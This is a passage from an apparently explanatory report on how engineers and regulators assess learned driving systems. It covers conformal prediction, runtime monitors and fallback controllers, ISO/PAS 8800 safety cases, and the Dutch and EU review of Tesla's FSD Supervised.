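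Disagreement therefore measures how far the training data leave the output undetermined for networks of this design. It can't reveal a mistake that all the members share, such as steering by the same banners, and it doesn't measure danger. In *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025) built five-member ensembles of two driving networks, UniAD and VAD. They tested whether the planned endpoints were more spread out when a plan would bring the car within a metre of another road user, which they count as a collision. When one colliding plan and one safe plan were picked at random, the colliding plan had the larger spread 60 per cent of the time with UniAD and 63 per cent with VAD, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

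That test was somewhat unfair to ensembles. All five UniAD members shared the same frozen perception layers, which saved training time but meant they could not disagree about whether an object was there. The same ensembles did better, at 82 and 70 per cent, when Xiong and colleagues counted the members whose planned paths overlapped with their own predictions of road users.

The spread of an ensemble may also be too large or too small. A region meant to contain the true position 95 per cent of the time may contain it much less often. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026) reports that its regions contained the true position close to 95 per cent of the time only after a further calibration step. This was true both for the version that used an ensemble and for the one that randomly switched off units.

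### Conformal prediction

That step, conformal prediction, turns the output of any regressor into an interval with a stated coverage, meaning the share of true values that fall inside. The simplest version, split conformal prediction, works as follows:

1. Set aside n calibration examples that played no part in training.
2. Compute the residual |tᵢ − f(xᵢ)| for each, where tᵢ is the target.
3. Choose the share of misses to accept, α, and let q be the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest residual. The brackets mean rounding up.
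4. For a new input x, output the interval f(x) ± q.

With n = 99 and α = 0.1, the rank is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so q is the 90th smallest residual. If that residual is 0.0012 and the network predicts a curvature of 0.010, the interval runs from 0.0088 to 0.0112.

The guarantee assumes only that the 99 calibration examples and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 is equally likely. The new residual is then equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100. It lies within q if its rank is at most 90, which has a probability of 90 per cent (or slightly more if there are ties). The guarantee holds however large or inaccurate the network is, but an inaccurate network gets a wide interval. A very small α requires a lot of data. To accept one miss in 10,000, a developer needs at least 9,999 calibration examples, and with exactly that many, q is the largest calibration residual.

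The 90 per cent is an average over all frames, so coverage can be much lower on some kinds of road. If 95 per cent of frames show a straight road and the rest show bends, the interval can cover 94 per cent of the straight frames and only 14 per cent of the bends and still reach 90 per cent overall.

Coverage also varies with the calibration examples the developer happens to draw. Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, drew 1,000 calibration sets of 1,000 recorded trajectories each from nuScenes. Average coverage was 90.1 per cent, but only 55 per cent of the sets reached the 90 per cent target. Choosing a slightly higher rank fixes this but modestly enlarges the predicted region. In their test, corrections that made nearly all the sets reach the target increased the region's radius from 24.0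 m to between 26 and 27 m.

### How driving breaks the guarantee

Consecutive frames are not exchangeable, nor are data from a rainy December and a sunny January. The car can also break exchangeability by acting on the intervals. If a planner keeps further away from other vehicles because their predicted positions are uncertain, the other drivers will react differently, and residuals recorded under the old planner no longer apply. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) proposes collecting new data with the new planner, recalibrating, and repeating until the intervals stop changing much.

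Long and colleagues tested the effect of a shift by calibrating on vehicles driving straight and testing on vehicles that turned. A simple formula that assumes constant speed and heading was used to predict a circle containing the vehicle's position six seconds later. The circle was meant to contain the vehicle 90 per cent of the time, but did so only 66.9 per cent of the time. Moving from Boston to Singapore hardly changed the errors, so a shift that is obvious to a person may not matter to a predictor, and a less obvious one may.

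They allowed for the shift by assuming a limit on it. Each error could grow by up to 5 m, and a further 5 per cent of cases could change by any amount. In effect, the method uses roughly the 95th percentile of the calibration errors instead of the 90th and adds 5 m. Coverage rose to 90.5 per cent, and the radius grew from 20 to 30 m. A stricter version that also protects against an unlucky calibration set reached 96.9 per cent with a radius of 37 m.

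The repair works, but someone has to specify the limit before the shift occurs, and Long and colleagues say that estimating it from data is an open problem. A circle with a radius of 30 m also covers every lane of most roads. A predictor better than one that assumes constant speed and heading would need a smaller circle, but a planner that had to avoid a circle even half that size would often be unable to move.

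*Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) describes two other adaptations, which weight the calibration examples. One gives more weight to examples that are likely under the new conditions. It needs correct weights, and no weighting can help if the calibration set has no sunny images. The other gives more weight to recent examples when conditions drift gradually. It guarantees only approximate coverage, with an error that depends on how fast conditions drift.

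### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution detector tries to recognise unfamiliar inputs directly. A common design uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a few numbers and then reconstructs it. The autoencoder learns to reconstruct ordinary road images well by training on them, so a large reconstruction error suggests that an image is unusual.

A detector can also monitor the driving network's errors. A car that predicts where a cyclist will be in two seconds can check the prediction two seconds later. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) treats a lasting change in these errors as a sign of a shift and seeks the shortest detection delay for a given false-alarm rate. If 1 per cent of normal errors exceed a threshold and the car checks ten times a second, an alarm triggered by every large error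 would sound about every ten seconds. Waiting for five large errors in a row would delay the alarm by less than half a second. If errors were independent, false alarms would then occur about once in 30 years, but real errors come in runs, so false alarms would be far more frequent.

Unfamiliarity is an imperfect sign of danger. An autoencoder may flag an oddly painted lorry that the network handles well, and miss an ordinary junction where the plan is wrong. In *Drive the Thoughts* (2026), an autoencoder monitor called SelfOracle flagged only one or two of 15 challenge cases, depending on the version.

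Xiong and colleagues therefore trained a monitor to predict collisions instead of unfamiliarity. It is a small network that receives the planner's internal signals and the predicted movements of other road users relative to the planned path. They tested it on recordings with four planners:

| False alarms | Collision episodes missed, depending on the planner |
|---|---|
| One every 2 minutes | 46–66% |
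| One every 30 seconds | 16–29% |

Neither row describes a monitor that could control a car's brakes, since even the lower false-alarm rate means 30 needless alarms an hour. Xiong and colleagues point out that they could not measure a rate of one an hour, because their test recordings last only 50 minutes. *BATON* (2026) covers a different task, predicting when drivers will take over from an assistance system, and its best model predicted 28 per cent of the takeovers at one false alarm an hour.

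A monitor can also meet unfamiliar inputs. *Gating Before Commitment* (2026) tests one that can hold back a driving decision when the intentions of other road users are unclear. On ordinary city recordings, it gave a false alarm about once every three minutes. On motorway recordings from a different source, it gave 7.5 a minute, 22 times the city rate. Its lane estimator relied on a yellow centre line that those roads didn't have, and found a lane in only 4.5 per cent of frames. Somebody would notice these false alarms, but it would be harder to notice if a monitor stopped triggering on unfamiliar roads.

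### A checker and a fallback controller

An alarm is useful only if the car can respond safely. The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha developed for control systems, provides a way to do this. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller that normally drives but has no guarantee, a simple safe controller that can take over, and a monitor that switches between them.

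The safe controller can be simple because, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses, it only has to maintain or recover safety. A network that merges into traffic may have billions of weights, while a fallback that brakes while keeping the wheels straight needs a few lines of code that an engineer can verify.

The monitor has to switch to the fallback while the fallback can still succeed. For example, a car travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle in its lane needs 33.3 m to stop if it brakes at 6 m/s². If the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds and the brakes need 0.2 seconds to respond, the car may cover another 6 m first, so the monitor must brake before the distance falls below 39.3 m. More generally, the monitor lets a command through only if the car could still stop safely afterwards. If the car starts in a state from which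 it can stop safely, it can also do so from every later state, whatever the network outputs.

This argument resembles the proof for the cruise control network but doesn't involve analysing the network. It needs a correct model of the vehicle, working brakes and a correct distance measurement.

### A formula for following distance

When the obstacle is another moving car, the monitor can apply a safe-distance rule. The best-known set of such rules is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which researchers at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed in 2017. Its rule for following assumes that the car in front may brake as hard as it can at any moment. The car behind takes a time τ to respond and may still be accelerating in the meantime, then brakes with at least a certain strength. The minimum gap is the distance the rear car needs to stop minus the distance the front car needs:

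d = v_r·τ + ½·a·τ² + (v_r + a·τ)² / (2b_r) − v_f² / (2b_f)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, a is the rear car's maximum acceleration during the response time, and b_r is its guaranteed minimum braking. The strongest braking expected of the front car is b_f, which is at least b_r. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

For two cars at 30 m/s, with τ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b_r = 6 m/s² and b_f = 8 m/s², the formula gives

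15 + 0.25 + 80.1 − 56.3 ≈ 39 m

If both cars brake at 6 m/s², the required gap is 20 m. If worn tyres limit the rear car to 4 m/s² while the front car brakes at 8 m/s², the required gap is 79 m. The formula is exact, but the rule's safety depends on braking strengths that the car can't measure in advance.

Steering can have an envelope too. Sideways acceleration is the square of speed times curvature, so a limit of 3 m/s² at 30 m/s allows curvatures up to 0.0033. This would cut the faulty three-unit network's output of 0.009 by almost two thirds. But a car turning at the limit still moves 1.5 m sideways in the first second, enough to leave its lane. To prevent that, the checker needs the lane's position.

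### When the checker has the same blind spot

The following-distance rule is useless if the car hasn't detected the vehicle in front. If perception misses a stopped lorry and the checker relies on the same list of objects, the checker treats the road as empty and approves the plan.

In open-loop tests by Xiong and colleagues, 11 to 21 per cent of collisions, depending on the planner, involved an object that the planner had not detected. They also tested several monitors that could trigger the brakes in simulated dangerous situations. One was a rule that compares UniAD's plan with UniAD's own predictions of where others will be. This rule reduced collisions with stationary objects from 36.6 to 1.4 per cent of runs, but head-on collisions only from 85.2 to 81.6 per cent. Averaged across stationary, head-on and side scenarios, the collision rate was 23.7 per cent with their learned monitor,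 33.3 per cent with the rule and 63.9 per cent without a monitor. More than half of the head-on runs still ended in a collision with the learned monitor.

Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, prove a general result about this problem. They model the software as a network of functions in which faults can spread along the connections. If the checker uses nothing that also feeds the learned detector, a fault in the detector or anything before it can't by itself cause a collision. This guarantee is lost if the checker takes data from a stage that also feeds the detector, because a fault there can mislead both.

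Even a small overlap in what causes the detector and the checker to miss obstacles makes them much more likely to miss the same one. If each misses one obstacle in 10,000 and their misses are independent, they both miss one in 100 million. If a tenth of the detector's misses have a cause that also makes the checker miss the obstacle, they both miss about one in 100,000, which is a thousand times as many.

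### Different sensors and simpler detection

The usual solution is to give the checker its own sensors. NVIDIA, for example, advocates diverse and redundant sensors, computers and software, though its safety report gives no measurements of how much this helps. Radar and laser scanners (LiDAR) measure distance directly and don't need daylight, so low sun that interferes with a camera usually doesn't affect them.

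Bansal and colleagues use a LiDAR detector that groups measured points by geometry, without learning. It is guaranteed to detect any obstacle at distance x whose height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. Engineers can use this guarantee to calculate a car's highest safe speed. With illustrative values of k = 0.01 and b = 0.2 m, the detector would be certain to detect a 60 cm obstacle only within 40 m. A car that needs half a second to respond and brakes at 6 m/s² can stop in that distance from at most about 19 m/s, which is inconveniently slow for a motorway.

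The guarantee assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles are stationary or moving away. It covers whether an obstacle exists, not what it is. The checker uses a different algorithm from the learned driving network, but in the experiments LiDAR is an input to both, so a dirty or failed scanner could affect both.

Bansal and colleagues also let the checker use one learned result, the position of the lanes, so that it doesn't make a full stop for an obstacle in the next lane. The car brakes for obstacles in its own lane, only releases the accelerator for those in adjacent lanes, and ignores the rest. They argue that this keeps the original guarantee, because lane detection and obstacle detection don't depend on each other and a car with faulty lane detection is unsafe anyway. The two are independent in their diagram, but the same end-to-end network produces both. If they share early layers,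 one fault could make the network miss an obstacle and also place it in the wrong lane. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't cover both failing together. Detecting the lanes with a separate network would make that less likely.

### The cost of needless fallbacks

A checker could prevent nearly all collisions by keeping the car stationary, and a fallback layer tested in *Centaur* (Sima, Chitta and colleagues, 2025) came close to doing this. The planner scored 8,192 possible trajectories. When the scores suggested uncertainty, the fallback layer replaced the chosen trajectory with the most similar of 20 generally safe ones. Depending on the measure of uncertainty, the score for avoiding at-fault collisions rose from 98.4 to between 99.1 and 99.7, while the score for progress fell from 86.5 to between 8 and 13.

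They also report that their best uncertainty measure missed 37 per cent of the frames on which the planner failed. Its reported accuracy implies false alarms on about 24 per cent of the frames where the planner did not fail. These figures don't fit the progress scores. A detector with those rates would flag about 30 per cent of frames, and if the car had kept its original plans on the rest, progress could not have dropped below about 56. The fallback must have replaced many more plans than that, so the collapse in progress is probably an extreme case. The direction of the change is still plausible, because a detector that flags more frames catches more failures but also stops the car more often.

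Stopping unnecessarily can cause a crash. If two cars travel at 30 m/s and brake equally hard, a following driver who takes one second to react needs a gap of 30 m. If the front car brakes fully for no reason and the other is 20 m behind, they collide. Xiong and colleagues could not measure the harm from unnecessary braking because every scenario in their braking test was dangerous. They suggest braking less firmly when the monitor's confidence is lower. In Bansal and colleagues' design, the checker reports which limit the plan broke, and the planner can generate a new plan before the fallback takes over. This seems better than stopping immediately when there is time to replan. They tested the idea separately with another planner because the end-to-end network in their main experiments could not accept such limits.

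Sima and colleagues instead adjust the network during the drive. Their system uses the last four frames to calculate how to change the weights of the scoring layers so that the planner favors one direction more clearly, then takes one small training step. The planner's overall score rose from 90.3 to 92.6, with almost no loss of progress. This is much faster than the retraining in Las Vegas, but it uses no new correct answers, so it can make a planner more confident without making it right. In one of their examples, the planner was confidently wrong and the adjustment didn't change its choice. The test was open-loop. A proof about the original weights would also no longer apply after the first adjustment.

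Retraining between drives is easier to control. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) suggests that detected shifts can trigger retraining of the network and its detector, and a review of the conditions in which the vehicle may operate. The developer then has to recompute the conformal residuals and reset the alarm thresholds, because the old values are based on the old network's errors.

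## How standards and regulators accept a learned component

Proofs, simulations, test miles and monitors each support a limited claim about a car. Industry standards guide manufacturers in collecting and arranging this evidence. In Europe, a public authority decides whether the combined evidence is enough to put the car on the road. In the United States, the manufacturer decides, and a regulator can challenge the decision later.

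### Malfunctions, inadequate functions and learned errors

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions, such as a car hitting a stopped lorry because a failing memory chip corrupted the distance estimate or a programmer swapped two variables. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where it could occur, and how easily the driver could prevent it. A higher rating requires a stricter development process.

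ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when every part works as designed but the function is inadequate for the situation, such as when a camera cannot pick out a white lorry against a low sun. Engineers search for the conditions that trigger these hazards, then improve the function or keep the car out of those conditions.

Most of a network's errors are inadequacies rather than malfunctions. If it misjudges the distance to a lorry because the training data contained few lorries, the computer has still carried out every calculation correctly. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), usually called ISO/PAS 8800, extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to learned components. It adapts clauses of ISO 26262 to deal with malfunctions, and it supplements ISO 21448 with a model of what causes inadequacies in an AI system. Engineers derive safety requirements from that model. ISO/PAS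 8800 also covers some components that ISO 21448 leaves out, such as an engine controller that uses AI to improve its performance but doesn't need to interpret the car's surroundings.

ISO/PAS 8800 doesn't specify how accurate a network has to be. ISO states that applications vary too widely, and the technology changes too fast, for it to set detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptably low risk. So each project has to make its own argument that its component is safe enough. The hazard analysis that the argument starts from is also outside the document's scope.

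### A stop sign, from hazard to test

Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, works through an example for the British standards body BSI. A network finds traffic signs in camera images, and the hazard is that the car drives past a stop sign. Engineers first decide how many missed stop signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable, though Hawkins doesn't give a number. They then consider the camera's frame rate, the car's top speed and its worst-case braking, and arrive at three requirements:

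- The network detects a stop sign on the car's path, in the correct location, in 95 per cent of frames where the sign is within 80 m.
- Where there is no stop sign, the network correctly reports none with a probability above 99 per cent per frame. (The original wording is ambiguous, but this is the most plausible reading.)
- The reported position is within 1.2 m of the true one.

A car travelling at 15 m/s takes 5.3 seconds to cover 80 m, so a camera running at 30 frames a second records about 160 frames in which the network could detect the sign. If misses were independent, the network would almost never miss the sign in all 160. But the 95 per cent is an average over frames, so a network that detects 19 out of 20 signs in every frame, and never detects the twentieth because a branch partly covers it, also meets the requirement. On roads with 100 stop signs per 1,000 miles, that network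 would miss five every 1,000 miles. Hawkins mentions that engineers can specify how many detections each sign needs, and a requirement in that form would be safer.

The limit on false detections is also loose. One false detection in 100 frames is one every 3.3 seconds, so the software that decides whether to stop has to wait for several detections in a row.

Hawkins then combines the three requirements into a single score, mean average precision, which must be at least 0.90 out of 1. It reflects how many signs the network finds, how many of its detections are correct and how well its boxes fit the signs. Engineers have to show that a score of 0.90 implies the three original requirements, since better-fitting boxes could make up for missed signs in the score. The network must reach this score across 1,728 combinations of conditions, with four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each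 of ambient light, damage to the sign and how much of the sign is hidden.

The team also sets requirements for the data, which consist of about 52,000 images from German roads with 43 classes of sign:

| Data requirement | How the team checked or met it |
|---|---|
| Images represent what the car's camera will see | A different camera took them, but with comparable performance and the same resolution |
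| All signs are ones found on British roads | The team removed German signs that Britain doesn't use |
| Each box contains the whole sign, including hidden parts | The team trained the labellers and checked random samples |
| Equal numbers of every sign in the British regulations | The team merged rare wildlife warnings into one class and used fewer speed-limit signs |
| Examples of every viable combination of conditions | The team added synthetic images where heavy rain was too rare |

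Some of these checks are lenient. Removing German signs doesn't supply the British ones that German roads lack. Covering every combination of conditions for each of the 43 classes would take at least 74,304 images. Many combinations may be impossible in practice, but the rest would still have very few images. Hawkins intends the example as a single pass through a process that a real project would repeat, so these gaps matter less than they would in a product, but they show how easily a team can record a requirement as met despite them.

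People who did not develop the network assemble a separate set of test images, which includes extreme conditions and difficult combinations, such as fog, poor light and a partly hidden sign. The team also uses a tool called DeepCert to add increasing amounts of artificial haze to images. The selected network keeps its score of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5, so the remaining risk includes thicker fog. Hawkins suggests that developers could allow the system to operate only up to a certain level of fog.

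The example starts from missed signs per 1,000 miles but doesn't convert these results back into that quantity. Its stated aim is for the network to spot stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver, but it includes no measurements of human drivers. A real safety argument would need both the conversion and the measurements.

### The same exercise for a distance estimate

For a regressor, engineers have to decide how large an error the car can tolerate, in which direction and for how long. Suppose a network estimates the distance to a stationary vehicle ahead, and a car travelling at 20 m/s brakes when the estimate falls to 45 m. The car has the same brakes as in the earlier fallback example, so it needs 37.3 m to stop, including the 4 m it covers before the brakes respond.

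If the estimate is at most 5 m too long, it will have fallen to 45 m by the time the true distance is 40 m. The car moves 0.67 m between frames, so it can tolerate three bad frames in a row after that point and still brake in time. A requirement for the network could therefore read:

*At speeds up to 20 m/s, when a stationary vehicle is 35 to 60 m ahead in the car's lane, the estimate shall exceed the true distance by no more than 5 m. Longer overestimates shall not last for more than three consecutive frames, except in at most one approach in 10,000.*

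A separate limit on underestimates, perhaps 10 m, would keep the car from braking hard too early and being hit from behind. Another requirement has to cover an empty road, because a plain regressor returns a distance even when there is no vehicle ahead.

The limit of one failure in 10,000 approaches comes from the vehicle-level analysis. Suppose the car is allowed to brake too late in at most one approach in a million, and a separate radar system brakes in time in 99 of every 100 cases where the network fails. The network can therefore be allowed to fail in at most one approach in 10,000. By the zero-failure rule, a tester needs about 30,000 independent approaches without a failure to support that rate at 95 per cent confidence.

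The data requirements change too. If the network judges distance by how far below the horizon a vehicle's wheels appear, its estimates depend on the height of the camera. Mounting the camera 10 per cent lower than in the training recordings makes a vehicle at 40 m seem to be 44.4 m away, which uses up nearly the whole tolerance, so "comparable" cameras would not be good enough. A balanced dataset also needs enough examples at each distance, as well as of each type of vehicle.

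### A safety case for the distance estimate

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For the distance network, it might begin like this:

- Main claim: at up to 20 m/s, in the stated conditions, the car brakes too late for a stationary vehicle in at most one approach in a million.
  - The requirement on the network is strict enough. Evidence: the stopping calculation and brake tests, including on wet roads.
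  - The network breaks the requirement in at most one approach in 10,000. Evidence: 30,000 independent test approaches, an audit of the data and a search for failures in simulation.
  - The radar system brakes in time in 99 per cent of the cases where the network fails. Evidence: track tests with deliberately wrong distance estimates and an analysis of causes that could affect both systems.
  - The car stays within the stated conditions, and the claims remain true after updates. Evidence: tests of the monitor, reports from cars in use and repeated tests after each retraining.

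The tree makes it easier to see where the argument could fail. If a tenth of the network's failures also disable the radar system, as a power fault might, the car will brake too late at least ten times as often as permitted, even if the network meets its requirement.

AMLAS, a method developed at the University of York by a group that includes Hawkins, helps engineers write the part of a safety case that covers the network. Its six stages are defining the component's role, setting requirements, managing data, training the network, verifying it and deploying it. Each stage has a template for its part of the safety argument. The BSI example goes through much the same stages.

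UL 4600, a standard first published in 2020 by the American safety organisation UL, covers the safety case for a whole autonomous product. Phil Koopman led its drafting. It lists many hazards and common mistakes, and developers must address each one or explain why it doesn't apply. The standard also requires independent assessment but doesn't set a minimum level of performance.

### Arguments that confirm a conclusion

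Someone who has to argue that a car is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, raised this objection in 2011 and recommended that analysts instead try to show how a system could be unsafe. A 2009 British review by Charles Haddon-Cave had described an example. A Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people involved assumed that an aircraft with decades of service must be safe anyway.

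Haddon-Cave proposed shorter documents, called "risk cases", that the equipment's operators could understand. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby propose that authors record "defeaters", specific reasons a claim might be false, and answer each one. For the distance network, a defeater might be that none of the 30,000 test approaches involved a low, empty trailer. The developer would then have to test the network on such trailers or exclude them from the claim, though excluding them makes sense only if the car can avoid them another way.

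Independent reviewers can also look for defeaters, but they depend on the developer to show them the relevant data. Measurements from cars in use are a stronger check if the developer states in advance which result would overturn a claim. For example, the developer could state in the safety case that three overestimates of more than 5 m in 10,000 approaches will trigger a review. This seems the most useful remedy because it doesn't depend on the author's willingness to change their mind.

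### European and UN rules

In Europe, a manufacturer needs type approval before it can sell a vehicle. An authority examines and tests examples of a design, and the approval applies to every vehicle built to that design. This works well for headlamps and brakes, because a laboratory can run all the relevant tests on them, but no laboratory can reproduce every situation a driving network will encounter.

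EU Regulation 2022/1426 created the first European type approval for automated driving systems. Eriksson (2026), in *A Laboratory on the Road*, identifies three ways it departs from traditional approval. The regulation limits each system to a stated operational design domain. Authorities test the whole system's behaviour in scenarios instead of examining how individual components work. Much of the evidence comes from road tests and post-sale surveillance, so testing a vehicle and selling it are no longer clearly separate.

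Eriksson concludes that approval never resolves the uncertainty about these systems, and that the public have become subjects in a continuing experiment. That is a fair description, but no practical amount of testing before sale would remove the uncertainty, since gathering evidence about deaths alone takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving. For regulators, it matters more whether surveillance after sale will detect a problem quickly, and whether anyone outside the company and the authority can see the results. Testing the whole system also leaves the network's own requirements largely to the manufacturer, so an authority may never directly check a requirement like the 5 m limit.

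United Nations regulations, which many countries outside the United States apply, distinguish automated driving from assistance for a human driver. UN negotiators approved a draft framework for automated driving in January 2026, according to EVXL's *Tesla FSD Supervised Clears the Netherlands* (2026). The draft creates no obligations until the UN's vehicle forum adopts it and countries apply it.

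UN Regulation 171, which covers driver assistance, is already in force, and further amendments were forthcoming in April 2026. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) falls under it because a person has to supervise the system.

### What the Dutch authority examined

On 10 April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's FSD Supervised for use in the Netherlands, the first such approval in Europe. Electrek's *Tesla gets FSD Supervised approved in the Netherlands* (2026) places the approval under Regulation 171. For the rules in that regulation that the system doesn't meet, Tesla relied on Article 39 of the EU's type-approval law, a procedure for new technologies that don't fit existing rules.

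Tesla asked for five exemptions. The first two would let the system start manoeuvres by itself, without asking the driver to hold the wheel, on motorways and on other roads respectively. The others would let it start manoeuvres even while the car was warning the driver to pay attention, corner harder than the regulation permits and, in some cases, exceed the speed limit to match surrounding traffic.

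To support its request, Tesla reported 40 to 69 per cent fewer major collisions in North America with the system active than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features, depending on the type of road. In Europe, its engineers drove 793,000 miles in eight countries without a collision that Tesla attributes to the system. They also ran over 230,000 short scenario tests in six cities, with a pass rate above 99 per cent and no event that Tesla considers critical to safety. At roundabouts, the pass rate was 98.9 per cent, so about 77 of 6,974 tests failed.

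Each result has a weakness. Tesla acknowledges that its North American comparison doesn't adjust for weather, traffic or time of day, so drivers may have used the system in easier conditions. RDW has said the American and European versions of the software aren't comparable. By the zero-failure rule, 793,000 miles without a collision exclude only rates above about 3.8 per million miles, which is close to the human crash rate of 4.06 that Teoh and colleagues found in the American cities where Waymo operates. Tesla's European cars also had trained drivers ready to take over.

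RDW drew on more than Tesla's own evidence. Its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, published after a parliamentary debate in June, describes more than 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads, with over 1,000 test runs in busy cities and extreme weather. RDW also compared data from 1.8 million km driven in Europe with the system active against data from recent Teslas without it, and had its own experts review Tesla's statistical analysis.

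The public can't check most of this because it has Tesla's own evidence and RDW's summary of its review, but not the test results on which RDW based its decision. RDW says type approval involves commercially sensitive information, which limits what it can release. Popa (2026), in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*, reports that Tesla asked for the safety file to stay sealed.

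### Objections and answers

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group in Brussels, sent RDW nine questions six days after the approval. ETSC's *Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) asks for evidence that the system improves safety beyond the automatic braking and lane keeping that EU law already requires. It also asks how well the system detects that a driver is holding a phone, how hands-off driving affects reaction times, and whether RDW had tested the system at night.

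In its June explanation, RDW answers some of ETSC's concerns about testing and data, but gives no figures on reaction times or phone use. In April, RDW had called the system safer than other driver assistance systems because it monitors the driver continuously and strictly. In June, RDW called it "at least as safe", again citing the monitoring.

The approval therefore depends heavily on the human supervisor. Tesla similarly argues that driver monitoring and education are part of the system's safety, so nobody should judge it only by how well it carries out manoeuvres. This is reasonable for a supervised system, but it makes the safety case depend partly on the driver's attention, which may decline after months of uneventful driving. ETSC notes that the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) linked drivers' overreliance on assistance systems to two fatal crashes.

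Tesla's main evidence on driver attention is that only 2.5 per cent of 513 million lane changes in North America came within seven seconds after a warning from the driver-monitoring system. This figure can't show whether the monitoring works. If the system failed to detect that a driver was looking at a phone, it would not issue a warning, and Tesla would count the driver as attentive. An independent study would have to compare the warnings with a separate record of what drivers were doing.

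ETSC's *Tesla “FSD (Supervised)”* (2026), a letter to transport ministers, urged them not to recognise the Dutch approval until someone other than Tesla had publicly answered such questions. It pointed out that drivers in the Netherlands had filmed the system crossing solid lane lines, and that American regulators were investigating it for running red lights and for failing to warn drivers when its cameras were degraded. The camera problem raises the question of whether the car can tell when its network is receiving unreliable images.

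Reports about how Tesla presented its data added to the dispute. An ETSC spokesman said Tesla should give its data to a university for independent verification, according to Reuters' *Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* (2026). The Dutch transport minister denied that RDW had based its approval on Tesla's statistics, according to Sterling's *Dutch transportation minister defends Tesla FSD approval*.

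The News' *Tesla FSD Europe approval faces safety doubts* summarises a later Reuters investigation. Seven traffic-safety researchers said that Tesla's sample with the system active was far too small to compare crash rates. They also considered some of its substitutes for crashes, including hard braking, horn use and indicator use, poor measures of danger. Emails showed that RDW had proposed a less detailed review after Tesla disputed a bill for €365,000. RDW replied that it assesses all manufacturers objectively and independently. The emails don't show that the review missed anything, but without the test results outsiders can't tell whether it did.

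After the approval, RDW reported that nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million km in the Netherlands by June with no "relevant incidents". RDW's explanation doesn't define the term, but if it covers all serious crashes, the figures rule out a serious-crash rate above about one per 8 million km. The distance is too short to show anything about deaths, because only about 0.16 would be expected at the American death rate that Kalra and Paddock used.

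### Where the approval stands

Under the Article 39 procedure, other countries can recognise the Dutch approval for their own roads while the EU decides. Belgium, Denmark, Estonia and Lithuania had done so by the end of June, according to ETSC (2026), although a Danish motoring association said it had found a serious error in the system's behaviour. The Finnish transport agency, Traficom (2026), chose to assess the system for Finnish conditions. By late 2026, nearly a dozen countries had followed the Netherlands.

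EU-wide approval needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65 per cent of the population. Germany's transport minister backed approval in October, as Stan reported in *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software* (2026). France said it would not authorise the system in its existing form, and Sweden's transport administration objected that the system can exceed speed limits.

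As concessions, Tesla renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe and reduced the amount by which it can exceed the speed limit from 50 to 10 per cent. Afonso (2026), in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*, reports that RDW approved the changes in November. On a road with a limit of 100 km/h, the maximum fell from 150 to 110 km/h. At the same braking strength, a car needs almost twice the distance to stop from 150 km/h as from 110 km/h. The reduction came from political negotiation with Germany after the original approval, which suggests that the Dutch review alone had not settled how much speeding was acceptable.

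By 1 December 2026, the EU had still not decided whether to approve Tesla's self-driving technology. Reuters' *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026) gives 15 December as the committee's new meeting date, and the draft agenda allows for a vote. Jakobi, in *Tesla Assisted Driving*, reports that the European Commission requires further safety changes before it grants approval. According to the Danish road authority, cited in TechCentral.ie's *Tesla's Christmas wish*, if the EU rejects the application, the Dutch approval will lapse after six months and countries will have to withdraw the approvals based on it.

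### Evidence before sale and after

European authorities can question a manufacturer before the first car is sold, but US federal policy lets manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and it requires no advance approval of driver assistance software. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate vehicles already on the road and order a recall if it finds a safety defect. In 2024, for example, after four crash reports, NHTSA demanded information from Tesla on whether its system gives drivers enough feedback to recognise when conditions exceed the system's capabilities.

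| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Before sale | The manufacturer certifies its own vehicles | An authority reviews the evidence and runs its own tests |
| Software updates | No advance approval | The authority tests updates first and can refuse them |
| After sale | Crash reports, federal investigations and recalls | Reports to the approval authority, monthly in Tesla's case |
| Independent crash investigation | NTSB | No equivalent European body |

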